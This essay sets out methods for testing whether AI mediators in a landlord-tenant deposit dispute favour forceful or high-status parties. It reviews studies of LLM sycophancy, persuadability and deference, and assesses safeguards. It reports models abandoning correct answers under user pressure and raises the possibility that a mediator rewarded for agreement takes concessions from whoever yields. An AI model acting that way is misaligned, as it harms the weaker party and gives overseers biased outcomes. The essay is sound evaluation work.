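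In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one side's offer. An AI mediator cannot impose an offer, but the tester can ask it which one is closer to the expected judgment. If the mediator picks the tenant's $1,800 over the landlord's $600 and then proposes $1,200, it is probably splitting the difference. Farber and Bazerman found that arbitrators' decisions implied much the same view of the appropriate award whether they had to choose an offer or could set the amount themselves, so the mediator's choice should be a fair guide to how it sees the case.

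The main test is to change only the landlord's offer. But an offer can carry information. A landlord who offers $600 might know of a weakness in the tenant's evidence, and a mediator could reasonably take that into account. To rule this out, the tester can tell the mediator that a computer drew the opening offers at random. If its proposals still follow the lower offer, the information an offer might carry doesn't explain why.

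### Seeking acceptance

A mediator that aims for agreement has a reason to ask for concessions from whichever party is more likely to make them. Suppose these are the chances that each party accepts a proposal:

| Proposal | Forceful landlord accepts | Mild tenant accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,440 | 50% | 95% | 48% |
| $1,200 | 95% | 85% | 81% |

The last column assumes that the landlord and tenant decide independently. A mediator that picks the amount most likely to produce a deal will propose $1,200. If the tenant is the forceful party and the chances are reversed, the same reasoning leads to $1,680. The assertiveness effect is $480, although the mediator has not misjudged the evidence or given the landlord's offer any special weight.

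Developers could unintentionally make a mediator favour the more stubborn party by training it to raise its agreement rate or by choosing the version that settles the most cases. The closest evidence from AI mediators is the poisoned-sheep dispute in AgentMediation, where the mediator may have been looking for a figure that the man who pleaded poverty would accept. The short-cut resolutions that Wei and colleagues found are also relevant, but neither example shows that rewarding agreement causes this bias.

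Human arbitrators may have similar motives. Bazerman and Farber suggest that arbitrators consider the parties' offers partly to make the award acceptable to both sides and partly so that both sides will hire them again. The experiment did not test either motive. Its participants could answer anonymously and had no future business at stake, yet the offers still influenced them. Either those motives are not the whole explanation, or the arbitrators were following habits from paid work.

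To isolate this cause, the tester keeps the offers and arguments the same and gives the mediator a confidential note that has no bearing on who owes what. In half the runs, the note describes the tenant as someone who usually gives way in the end, and in the other half it describes the landlord that way. If the tenant gets $1,250 when the note is about the tenant and $1,600 when it is about the landlord, the mediator is taking concessions from whoever seems willing to make them.

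The tester can also vary the mediator's instructions, telling it in one version to reach an agreement if at all possible and in the other to propose terms that reflect the likely court result, even if a party rejects them. If assertiveness has less effect under the second version, that would suggest that the goal of reaching agreement is a cause. If the effect stays the same, the goal could still be a cause, because the model may have learned to pursue agreement in training and may continue to do so under different instructions. A tester could settle that only by comparing versions of the model trained with and without a reward for agreement.

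### Yielding to assertion

Language models sometimes abandon a correct answer because a user disagrees with it, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. Experiments on sycophancy usually involve a single user pressing the model, so they are only indirect evidence that a model mediating between two parties would favour the more forceful one.

The timing of the objection can matter a lot. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, asked five models 500 medical questions and had a simulated user make a false claim, either in the opening question or after the model had answered correctly. Across 1.2 million trials, the models gave in 2.5% of the time when the claim came first and 7.0% when it came as a challenge. The two rates measure slightly different events, because the second counts only reversals of a correct answer. When challenged, GPT-OSS-120B gave in 0.4% of the time,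 compared with 14.1% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

Citing several invented sources raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.1% when the false claim came in the opening question, but lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7% when the claim came as a challenge. In their written reasoning, the models examined the fake sources more closely after they had already given an answer, which may explain the difference. A landlord who objects to a mediator's estimate might therefore do better by simply denying it than by citing a dubious document.

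*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) also found that a plain statement was the most effective form of pressure. The researchers showed five models images such as clock faces and pathology slides, then had a user give a wrong answer in one of five ways. When the wrong answer came with the question, the models adopted it 58% of the time if the user simply stated it, 45% if the user claimed authority, 40% if the user said that others agreed, and 24% if the user expressed strong confidence. If mediators respond the same way, a tester who makes the landlord sound more certain might find little effect and wrongly conclude that assertion doesn't matter.

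Unlike Ping and colleagues, Islam and colleagues did not find that challenging an earlier answer was generally more effective. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer more often when challenged (51% against 40%), while Grok 4.2 did so much less often (11% against 37%). Neither experiment had the user repeat the claim over several turns, but Islam and colleagues cite a study in which seventeen models conformed more as the pressure continued.

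Sycophancy may be much weaker when two parties are present. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave models an argument against their own conclusion in a legal case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 11% of the time when the argument was part of a fresh question, but 55% of the time when a user made the same argument in reply to its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis expect this effect to largely disappear when two sides argue, because there is no single user to agree with.

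That reasoning applies to a joint session but not to a caucus, where the mediator talks to one party alone. A forceful landlord in a private chat with an AI mediator is in nearly the same position as the user in these experiments. The tester should therefore apply the same pressure in both settings.

In each setting, the landlord writes "the photographs prove nothing" once in some runs and six times in others, without adding new reasons. The runs with one statement need neutral text added to make them as long as the others, since length alone may influence the mediator. The landlord should also object before the mediator gives an estimate in some runs and after it in others.

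If the tenant's payment falls, the tester can check whether the landlord changed the mediator's reasoning or only its proposal. Islam and colleagues did this by giving models back the reasoning they had produced without pressure and letting them answer again. On mathematical problems, this restored the correct answer in 79% of the cases where pressure had changed it. In the deposit dispute, the tester can give the mediator back the assessment it wrote before the landlord's objections and ask for a new proposal. A return from $1,190 to about $1,440 would suggest that the objections had lowered the payment by changing the assessment.

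### Persuasion by better argument

Suttle and Lillis also tested what happens when one side has the better advocate. They used 15 appeal cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one human judge had dissented in every case. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty set-ups acted as judges, including three of the four advocate models. Some set-ups were the same model with more or less time to reason. Each AI judge read the facts and one argument per side, always from different advocates, and chose a winner.

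The advocates argued for either side at random, so one that won much more than half its cases was winning because of its arguments, not because it had the stronger side. For any two advocates, a judge's persuadability is

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the number of cases each advocate won and n is the number of cases they argued against each other. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, p is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. The scale runs from 0, when both win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. Chance differences also count towards p, because the formula ignores which advocate is ahead. With 100 cases per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would average about 0.04.

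Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges' persuadability ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time. The table converts some judges' scores into win rates and adds the results of two further experiments. In one, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they showed the judge only an argument against the conclusion it had reached on its own.

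| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, average | Stronger advocate wins, most uneven pair | Reversing the order changes the result | One-sided argument changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 70% | 82% | 26% | 93% |
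| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The last two Gemini figures are for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5-nano was probably less swayed by the better advocate because it could not identify the better argument. It looks like the hardest judge to sway in the first two columns, but reversing the order changed its decision more than half the time, and a one-sided argument changed it 82% of the time. A mediator with a small assertiveness effect might have the same weakness, so the tester should also check that its settlements change when the evidence does.

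If the landlord's advocate finds a valid point that the tenant's has missed, a mediator should take it into account. The concern is that when both advocates make the same points, the mediator could favour the one who writes better. Suttle and Lillis tried several ways of separating the effect of better points from the effect of better writing.

In one experiment, the same model argued against itself, with one copy given the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. That copy won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, at rates between 51% and 68%. This suggests that legal content matters, though only one of the eight results was significant by itself. Persuadability also tended to be higher for American cases, where the models' legal knowledge is probably strongest, than for Irish ones, as one would expect if the judges were responding partly to legal substance.

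Other results suggest that the model judges also respond to something other than persuasiveness. Two law graduates compared pairs of the same arguments, and both rated GPT-5.1 the most persuasive, as the models did. But the models consistently rated GPT-4o the least persuasive, and neither graduate did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are not a reliable standard either. Some judges, including all four Qwen set-ups, favoured whoever made more points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured whoever made fewer, so a landlord who lists nine objections could gain with one mediator and lose with another.

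These results are about judges, who choose a winner, and cases with no agreed answer. The effect may be smaller in a dispute with clear evidence. But the terms can change even if the mediator doesn't change its mind about who is right. If better writing lowers its estimate of the tenant's chance of winning from 80% to 75%, the expected judgment falls by $90.

To test whether a mediator favours the more forceful party, the tester writes a landlord's case in a dispute with a tenant twice, once fluently and once clumsily. Lawyers confirm that both versions make the same points from the same evidence, so any difference in the settlement comes from presentation. A third version adds one valid legal point to the clumsy text, which shows how much the mediator responds to substance. The tenant's statement stays the same throughout, and each party goes first in half the runs.

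### Deference to status

A mediator may also believe a party because of who that party is. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Power Echoes*, studied this with 50 people who judged disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site. They used a five-point scale to rate which side they supported. Half also saw a suggestion labelled as coming from AI.

The researchers inserted or changed one cue at a time in 100 real disputes, such as a threat or an appeal to a rule, while keeping the core facts. For all but one of the cues, they made one version with the cue in the customer's statement and another with it in the business's. The table shows the six cues that shifted support significantly in at least one group, always towards the business.

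| Cue | People alone | With a suggestion labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that a rule applies | Favoured the business | Stronger |
| Giving a link with no content | No significant effect | Favoured the business |
| Threatening consequences | Favoured the business | Weaker |
| Mentioning compensation | Favoured the business | Weaker |
| Using technical terms | Favoured the business | No longer significant |
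| Adding irrelevant text | Favoured the business | Weaker |

People responded to who was speaking as well as to the words, and some cues helped the business even when the customer used them. When customers wrote more, support for the business rose by about 12 percentage points. In interviews, participants described technical terms from a business as credible detail, but similar language from a customer as a deliberate attempt to win support.

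The evidence is strongest for threats and compensation, the only two of the ten cues tested that remain statistically significant after Holm's correction is applied to the results for people alone. The participants were also not professional mediators, and they chose which side to support without setting any terms.

No AI model took part, either. The researchers wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves, using the votes and reasons of the site's volunteer reviewers. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to advice they believe comes from AI, but not whether a model would favour the business. The results are relevant to human mediators who use AI assistants. The suggestions helped in some cases by drawing attention back to the points in dispute. In disputes with a threat, support for the customer was 12.1 percentage points higher among people who saw a suggestion than among those who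 didn't. But in disputes where someone cited a rule, the suggestions raised support for the business by 8.3 points. One participant reasoned that the rules must be reliable because the AI had cited them too.

The evidence on models again comes from sycophancy experiments with one user. Ping and colleagues found that, when a user challenged a correct answer, the models gave in 9.0% of the time to someone claiming to be a physician and 5.1% of the time to a layperson. After allowing for differences between questions and models, the odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high for the physician. In the experiment by Islam and colleagues, however, a claim of authority was less effective than a plain statement. Models may defer to some titles and not others, or more in medicine than elsewhere.

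A tester can check a mediator for deference by leaving every statement unchanged and adding only a description of the speaker, such as "a property manager with thirty years' experience". The description applies to the landlord in some runs and to the tenant in others. An empty link is another useful cue because it gives the mediator no information about the dispute and so should not change the terms.

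Adding the same cue to each party's statement in turn also shows whether the mediator is responding to the cue or deferring to status. If the tenant gets $60 less when the landlord adds an empty link and $60 more when the tenant adds one, the mediator is responding to the link, whoever supplies it. If the tenant gets $60 less in both cases, the mediator is treating the same link differently depending on who added it.

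### When several causes act together

A forceful landlord usually combines several of these tactics, and their effects may not simply add up. In a hypothetical case, the low offer alone costs the tenant $80, and refusing to move, repetition, fluent argument and a title cost $10 each, for a total of $120. But the tenant loses $250 when the landlord uses all five. The low offer might cost the tenant more once the other tactics have weakened the mediator's confidence in the tenant's case.

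The tester can look for this by also starting with the fully forceful landlord and removing one behaviour at a time. If replacing the low offer with a moderate one raises the payment to the tenant from $1,190 to $1,400, the low offer accounts for $210 of the tenant's loss when combined with the other behaviours, but only $80 by itself. Adding and removing each of the five behaviours individually takes 12 conditions, including the fully mild and fully forceful landlords, while testing every combination would take 32. Repeating the 12 with a forceful tenant brings the total to 23, since both sets share the condition in which everyone is mild.

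Even then, one behaviour can affect the proposal in more than one way. A low offer can lower the midpoint and also make the landlord seem unlikely to give way. Testers can help separate these effects by telling the mediator privately that the landlord is flexible, while leaving the offer at $600. If the proposal stays near $1,200, the mediator is probably splitting the difference. If it rises towards $1,440, the mediator had been avoiding a figure it predicted the landlord would reject.

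## Testing safeguards, and cases where the forceful party is right

The more forceful party in a dispute may have the better case. A tenant with dated photographs may interrupt, repeat the same point and refuse to compromise, but the landlord still owes them the money. If a mediator rewards pressure, an obvious remedy is to have it protect the quieter party, but tests of this safeguard need to include cases where the forceful party is right. Otherwise, a mediator that always sides with the quieter party will pass.

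### The four cells

The tester can catch such a mediator by varying the merits as well as the parties' manner. In the strong version of the deposit dispute, the tenant has an 80% chance of proving the $1,800 claim. In the weak version, the inspection report supports the landlord and the chance is 20%, so the expected judgment is 0.2 × $1,800 = $360 and the bargaining zone runs from $60 to $660. The tester runs each version with a forceful landlord and a quiet tenant, then with a quiet landlord and a forceful tenant.

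| Tenant | Landlord | Tenant's claim | Fair result | Mediator A | Mediator C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Forceful | Strong | $1,440 | $1,190 | $1,590 |
| Forceful | Quiet | Strong | $1,440 | $1,690 | $1,290 |
| Quiet | Forceful | Weak | $360 | $110 | $510 |
| Forceful | Quiet | Weak | $360 | $610 | $210 |

The fair result here is the expected judgment. Mediator A again gives forceful parties an extra $250, and Mediator C is the same model as Mediator A with an added instruction to protect the quieter party.

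Mediator C overcorrects, meaning that the quieter party ends up ahead of the expected judgment because it was quieter. This looks like an improvement in the first and last rows, where the quiet party has the better case. The quiet tenant gets $150 more than the expected judgment, and the quiet landlord pays $150 less. But in the second row, a forceful tenant with a strong claim loses $150, and in the third, a forceful landlord pays $150 too much on a weak one. A tester who checks only that quiet parties get at least what they are due will miss this. The tester should report overcorrection for each cell, because the average payment across the four is $900 for both mediators, the same as for a fair one.

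A swap test on the strong claim alone would expose Mediator C, since its assertiveness effect is −$300. Adding the weak claim also exposes a mediator that ignores the merits and settles every deposit dispute at about $1,440. Giving the weak claim a 20% chance works better than the 50% in the earlier example, because the bargaining zones for the strong and weak claims then don't overlap, so no single figure can fall within both.

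In real disputes, people with good evidence are probably more confident, so a mediator might reasonably treat confidence as a sign of a good case. The tester removes that connection by assigning manner and merits independently across the four cells. That seems right when the mediator has the lease, the photographs and the inspection report, because anyone can fake confidence, and it adds little to evidence the mediator can read directly.

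Human mediators also meet forceful parties on either side of a dispute. Resolution Systems Institute, which has run an eviction mediation programme in Kane County, Illinois, since 2021, published a toolkit in February for cases between a landlord's lawyer and a tenant without one. In *Tips for Managing Power Imbalances Between Landlord Attorneys and Tenants*, Wang, Shack and Henry (2026) warn that a lawyer may dominate through jargon, a fast pace and an authoritative tone, while a tenant may do so by speaking at length, interrupting or returning repeatedly to a grievance that the landlord can't fix. In both cases, they advise the mediator to interrupt, summarise what the person said, and ask to hear from the other side.

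### Adding one safeguard at a time

To test a safeguard, the tester runs the basic mediator in all four cells, then repeats the runs with that one safeguard added. The comparison should report three things:

- Fairness: how much closer the assertiveness effect comes to zero.
- Agreement: how many mediations settle, and what each party gets once impasses are included.
- Overcorrection: how far the quieter party ends up ahead of the expected judgment in each cell.

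The settlement rate matters because a safeguard can protect the tenant in cases that settle while sending more cases to court. Suppose it raises a quiet tenant's average settlement on the strong claim from $1,190 to $1,440 but lowers the settlement rate from 100% to 70%. Counting the cases that don't settle, the tenant averages 0.7 × $1,440 + 0.3 × $1,140 = $1,350, a gain of $160. The landlord's average cost rises by $340, to $1,530. The $180 difference between the landlord's added cost and the tenant's gain goes to court costs, and it is debatable whether the tenant's gain justifies the added cost.

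The tester should also run each safeguard with two mild parties and an even-handed mediator. The safeguard has nothing to correct in that case, so it should not change the terms. Someone also has to check the transcripts, because a mediator may ignore an instruction to hold a private meeting.

Testing the basic mediator and each of the four safeguards in four cells makes 20 conditions. Running 40 disputes five times in each condition takes 4,000 mediations. If settlements vary as much as in the earlier sample-size calculation, the tester can measure a safeguard's effect in each cell to within about $43. The tester can try combinations later, once it is clear which safeguards have an effect.

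The toolkit includes two of the four safeguards below, private meetings and pauses. Wang and colleagues based it on observed mediations, earlier research and advice from experienced mediators. They don't report whether the practices change settlement terms, so the safeguards need testing even when human mediators use them.

### Private meetings

Wang and colleagues recommend a private meeting when a tenant seems uncomfortable speaking in front of the lawyer, or when the mediator can't tell what the tenant is thinking. They also suggest meeting the lawyer alone to discuss whether the proposed terms will last.

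A private meeting can change a mediator's view of who is vulnerable. Pantín Parrish (2024), in *Sustaining Eviction Mediation Efforts “Post Pandemic”*, recalls an eviction dispute so heated that the bailiff knocked more than once to quiet the swearing. In private, the tenant's frustration turned to fear, and she asked for assurance that the police would not remove her from her home. A mediator that classed her as the forceful party based on the joint session would have protected the landlord's side instead of hers.

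Private meetings with an AI mediator also carry a risk, because a forceful landlord may find the model easier to sway when alone with it. The tester can run three versions, in which the mediator meets privately with only the tenant, only the landlord, or each of them in turn. The mediator might also misuse what it is told. In half the runs, the tenant can admit in private that $1,150 would be enough. If those tenants settle for less than the others, the mediator is using the admission against them.

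After a private meeting, the mediator can bring the quiet party's points into the discussion by presenting them as its own. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested this with 96 people in Korea. In each group of four, three "seniors" and one "junior" chose a team leader or a contractor in an online chat. The instructions steered the junior towards a different option from the seniors, and the junior believed that the seniors' evaluation would affect the junior's pay.

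Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o regularly questioned the majority view. In the other half it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about the private channel. These were the juniors' average results, with ratings from 1 to 7:

| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
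|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Juniors who could send private messages wrote more, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also felt less safe. Some had expected the AI to give their opinion more weight, but the group passed over that opinion. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Counterarguments alone made juniors happier with the process, but Lee and colleagues report that final decisions stayed largely the same. Across the experiment, decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time.

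The result bears on disputes only indirectly, because the groups' task had no correct answer and no money to divide. The sample was also small, with only about a dozen juniors using each version of the AI. Still, the result is a good reason to be careful with relayed arguments. A tester can have the tenant's best point come from the tenant in some runs and from the mediator in others, then compare the payments. The landlord should be played by a person, since a simulated landlord may not dismiss an AI as these seniors did. The experiment also shows that satisfaction is a poor measure of a safeguard, because the juniors liked the counterarguments even though they rarely got their way.

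### Telling both sides the likely court result

The toolkit includes a glossary, so that mediators can explain, for example, that a landlord can refile a case dismissed "without prejudice" but not one dismissed "with prejudice". It does not have mediators predict who would win. An AI mediator could make that prediction, which might help whichever party is wrong about the odds.

If a tenant with the strong claim thinks the chance of winning is 50%, an accurate forecast raises the lowest offer the tenant will accept from $600 to $1,140, which rules out the worst deals. Suppose instead that the tenant has the weak claim but thinks it is strong. The tenant wants at least $1,140 and the landlord will pay no more than $660, so they can't agree. The same safeguard lowers the tenant's minimum to $60 and makes a settlement possible. Here the forecast supports the landlord, regardless of how forceful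 the landlord is.

All this depends on the forecast being right. If the mediator gives the strong claim a 60% chance of winning, it will calculate an expected judgment of $1,080, which is less than the tenant would get on average by going to court. The tester should therefore try the safeguard once with the true odds supplied, to see whether accurate forecasts help, and once with the mediator's own estimate, to see whether this mediator can make them.

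Even an accurate forecast can help the forceful party, because a landlord who knows the tenant's odds and costs can work out the tenant's minimum and offer barely more. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues tested this kind of disclosure with ten recent models. Two copies of a model bargained over the price of one item. The seller knew its cost, and the buyer knew its value. In the "coarse" version, both also knew that a profitable price existed. In the "full" version, they knew each other's exact figures.

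The researchers scored each agreement by how evenly it divided the gains. With price p, cost c and value v, the score is

4 × (v − p) × (p − c) / (v − c)²

which is 1 for an equal split and 0 if one side takes everything. When GPT-5.1 had four messages per negotiation, full disclosure raised its agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%, but the average score of its agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. A deal that scores 0.84 splits the gains 70/30, and one that scores 0.24 splits them about 94/6. On the $600 at issue in the deposit dispute, that would be the difference between $180 and about $38 for the weaker side.

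Most of the advantage went to whoever spoke first. With two messages, full disclosure raised the share GPT-5.1's sellers received from 68.8% to 97.3% when they spoke first, and cut it from 27.4% to 0.4% when they spoke second. Longer talks often helped the second speaker. With six messages and full disclosure, Claude Opus 5.5's agreements averaged 0.92, close to an equal split, while Grok 4.7's averaged 0.17. A tester who used only one of these models to play the parties could reach the wrong conclusion about the safeguard.

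Informing only the weaker party doesn't reliably help either. In the two-message game, sellers who alone knew both figures did better than under coarse disclosure when they made the offer, but when the buyer made it, nine of the ten models did no better or did worse as informed sellers. A quiet tenant who learns the odds may therefore gain little if the landlord still makes the first offer.

No player in these games owed another anything, so the results show how models use information about each other's limits, not how they would respond to a statement about the law. A court forecast also gives the parties a figure, $1,440, that the tenant can point to and the mediator can defend. The tester can separate the two kinds of information by announcing only the expected judgment in some runs and adding what each side would be left with after costs in others. If tenants do well in the first version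 and worse in the second, the mediator should not disclose the parties' limits.

Erdogan and colleagues also compared direct bargaining with mediation. Two agents traded two kinds of goods, either by negotiating or by voting privately on a mediator's proposal. The mediator was a third copy of the same model, instructed to maximise the agents' total gains. With exact values, it came close to the maximum. With less information, the agents did better negotiating directly, because they could learn about each other through conversation, while the mediator could not ask questions.

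They report the total gains from this comparison but not who received them, so the comparison can't show whether the mediator was fair. Maximising total gains is also little use as a goal in the deposit dispute, because any settlement saves the parties the same $600. A mediator with that goal has no reason to prefer $1,440 to $1,150.

### Pausing for advice

Tenants who feel overwhelmed may agree just to end the session. Wang and colleagues give the example of a tenant who answers "I don't mind" to one term after another. They advise mediators to slow down, take a break and ask the tenant to explain the terms in their own words, because a tenant who stays silent after "Any questions?" may only be embarrassed. These pauses are meant to help the tenant understand the agreement. A pause to get independent advice goes beyond what the toolkit recommends, and a tester who adds one has to separate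 the effect of the advice from the effect of the delay.

Three versions are enough: no pause, a pause in which the tenant only rereads the terms, and a pause in which the tenant consults an adviser. In a simulation, the adviser can be another model with the full file. It has to be honest about weak claims too, because an adviser that encouraged every tenant to hold out would help with the 80% claim but cause needless impasses with the 20% one. Delay also costs the tenant money. At $20 per round of talks, a three-round pause is worthwhile only if it improves the terms by more than $60.

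A simulated tenant doesn't get tired or frightened, so only an experiment with people can show whether a break helps someone calm down. Advice may not change the terms if the other side won't negotiate, as Summers found with New York tenants who had lawyers.

The tester should also check what the agreement leaves out. Wang and colleagues describe tenants who agree to move out and think the matter is closed, although the landlord can still pursue them for unpaid rent. A deposit settlement of $1,440 is worth less if the landlord can still sue for $500 of repairs, and a good adviser would notice this before the tenant signed.

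### A floor under the mediator's proposals

A mediator could refuse to propose terms that leave either party worse off than going to court. On the strong claim, it would propose nothing below $1,140 or above $1,740. These limits have to change with the strength of the evidence. If the mediator kept the $1,140 floor for the weak claim, the landlord would refuse every proposal, and the case would go to court. The floor is meant to protect the tenant, but the tenant would end up with $60 on average, $300 less than under a fair settlement. The landlord would also be $300 worse off.

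Two recent papers build floors of this kind into software that generates proposals. Both use diffusion models, which start from random numbers and refine them step by step, here into a payoff for each party. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) corrects the last steps so that each party receives at least the value of its alternative and the payoffs move towards the Nash solution. The paper measures how often proposals gave both parties at least that minimum, and how the product of the parties' gains compared with the highest possible product.

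On invented bargaining problems, the correction raised the share of proposals that respected both alternatives from 93.9% to 100%, and the product of the gains from 24% to 99% of the maximum. Singh and colleagues also tested it on records of people dividing camping supplies and of negotiations over books, hats and balls. The uncorrected model already respected both alternatives in all of these cases, so they provide little evidence about the floor, although the product of the gains did improve. They chose the settings for each dataset using the same test cases on which they report results, so the results may be better than they would be on new cases.

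Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, adds the parties' dialogue as an input and introduces two more constraints. Each party should get at least a proportional share, and the difference between their payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1, should stay within 0.15. Singh reports that at least 99.7% of proposals gave both parties more than their alternatives and the differences stayed within the limit.

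A limit on inequality may suit two campers dividing firewood, but it can be badly wrong in a dispute over a debt. If the tester applied it to the full $1,800, every proposal would fall between $765 and $1,035, which is outside both bargaining zones: too low for the strong claim and too high for the weak one. If the tester applied it only to the $600 saved by settling, it would allow a sensible $1,395 to $1,485 on the strong claim. So the limit is useful only after someone has assessed the merits, which neither system does. Neither paper includes a test with a forceful party, or one in which anyone was asked to accept a proposal.

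The tester should record the signed settlement as well as the AI mediator's proposals, because a mediator may refuse to suggest $900 and the tenant may still accept it from the landlord. The floor could also become a target. If settlements with a forceful landlord cluster at $1,150, the landlord has probably worked out where the mediator stops objecting, and the tenant is protected from the worst deals but gains very little of the $600.

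### Whether safeguards breach neutrality

Each safeguard invites the objection that a mediator who helps one side is no longer neutral. In *New Toolkit Helps Mediators Manage Power Imbalances Within Eviction Cases*, Wang (2026) asks how a mediator can balance power "without going too far in assisting the tenant". She describes mediators who hesitated when tenants asked what a legal term meant, because they had no clear guidance, and notes that many mediators are careful to separate legal information from legal advice. A landlord could object that they agreed to a neutral mediator, and that a mediator who corrects the tenant's view of the odds may cost them several hundred dollars. Landlords who expect this may refuse to mediate.

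One reply is that the mediator can apply the same rule to both sides. Wang and colleagues advise giving everyone the same explanations, even if one party has heard them before, and asking everyone to turn off their cameras if one person's camera doesn't work. Giving both sides a forecast follows the same principle. The forecast will still help one party more, but only because that party was more mistaken. In the weak version of the deposit dispute, that party is the tenant.

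Another reply is that mediation rests on the parties' agreement, and a tenant who doesn't understand the terms hasn't meaningfully agreed to them. The tenant's understanding also benefits the landlord, since Wang and colleagues expect tenants who understand an agreement to be more likely to keep it. Doing nothing isn't obviously neutral either, because if the mediator lets the lawyer dictate and explain the terms, the lawyer is effectively running the mediation.

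These replies work well for plain language, pauses and private meetings offered to both sides. They are weaker for forecasts, because a mediator who predicts the judgment has taken a view of the case and may be wrong. They are weakest for the floor, because a mediator who won't propose $1,100 to a tenant who knows the odds and would gladly take it today is substituting its own judgment for the tenant's. A warning that going to court is worth $1,140 on average would respect the tenant's choice more than a refusal, and testers can compare the two.

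Comparing the four cells can settle part of this argument. If a safeguard raises the quiet tenant's settlement on a strong claim to $1,440, and the forceful landlord facing a weak claim still pays about $360, it is hard to argue that the safeguard favours tenants. If that landlord's payment rises to $510, the objection is correct. The tester should also count how often forceful parties with the better case walk out, since a landlord may leave because of the mediator's behaviour before there are any terms to measure.
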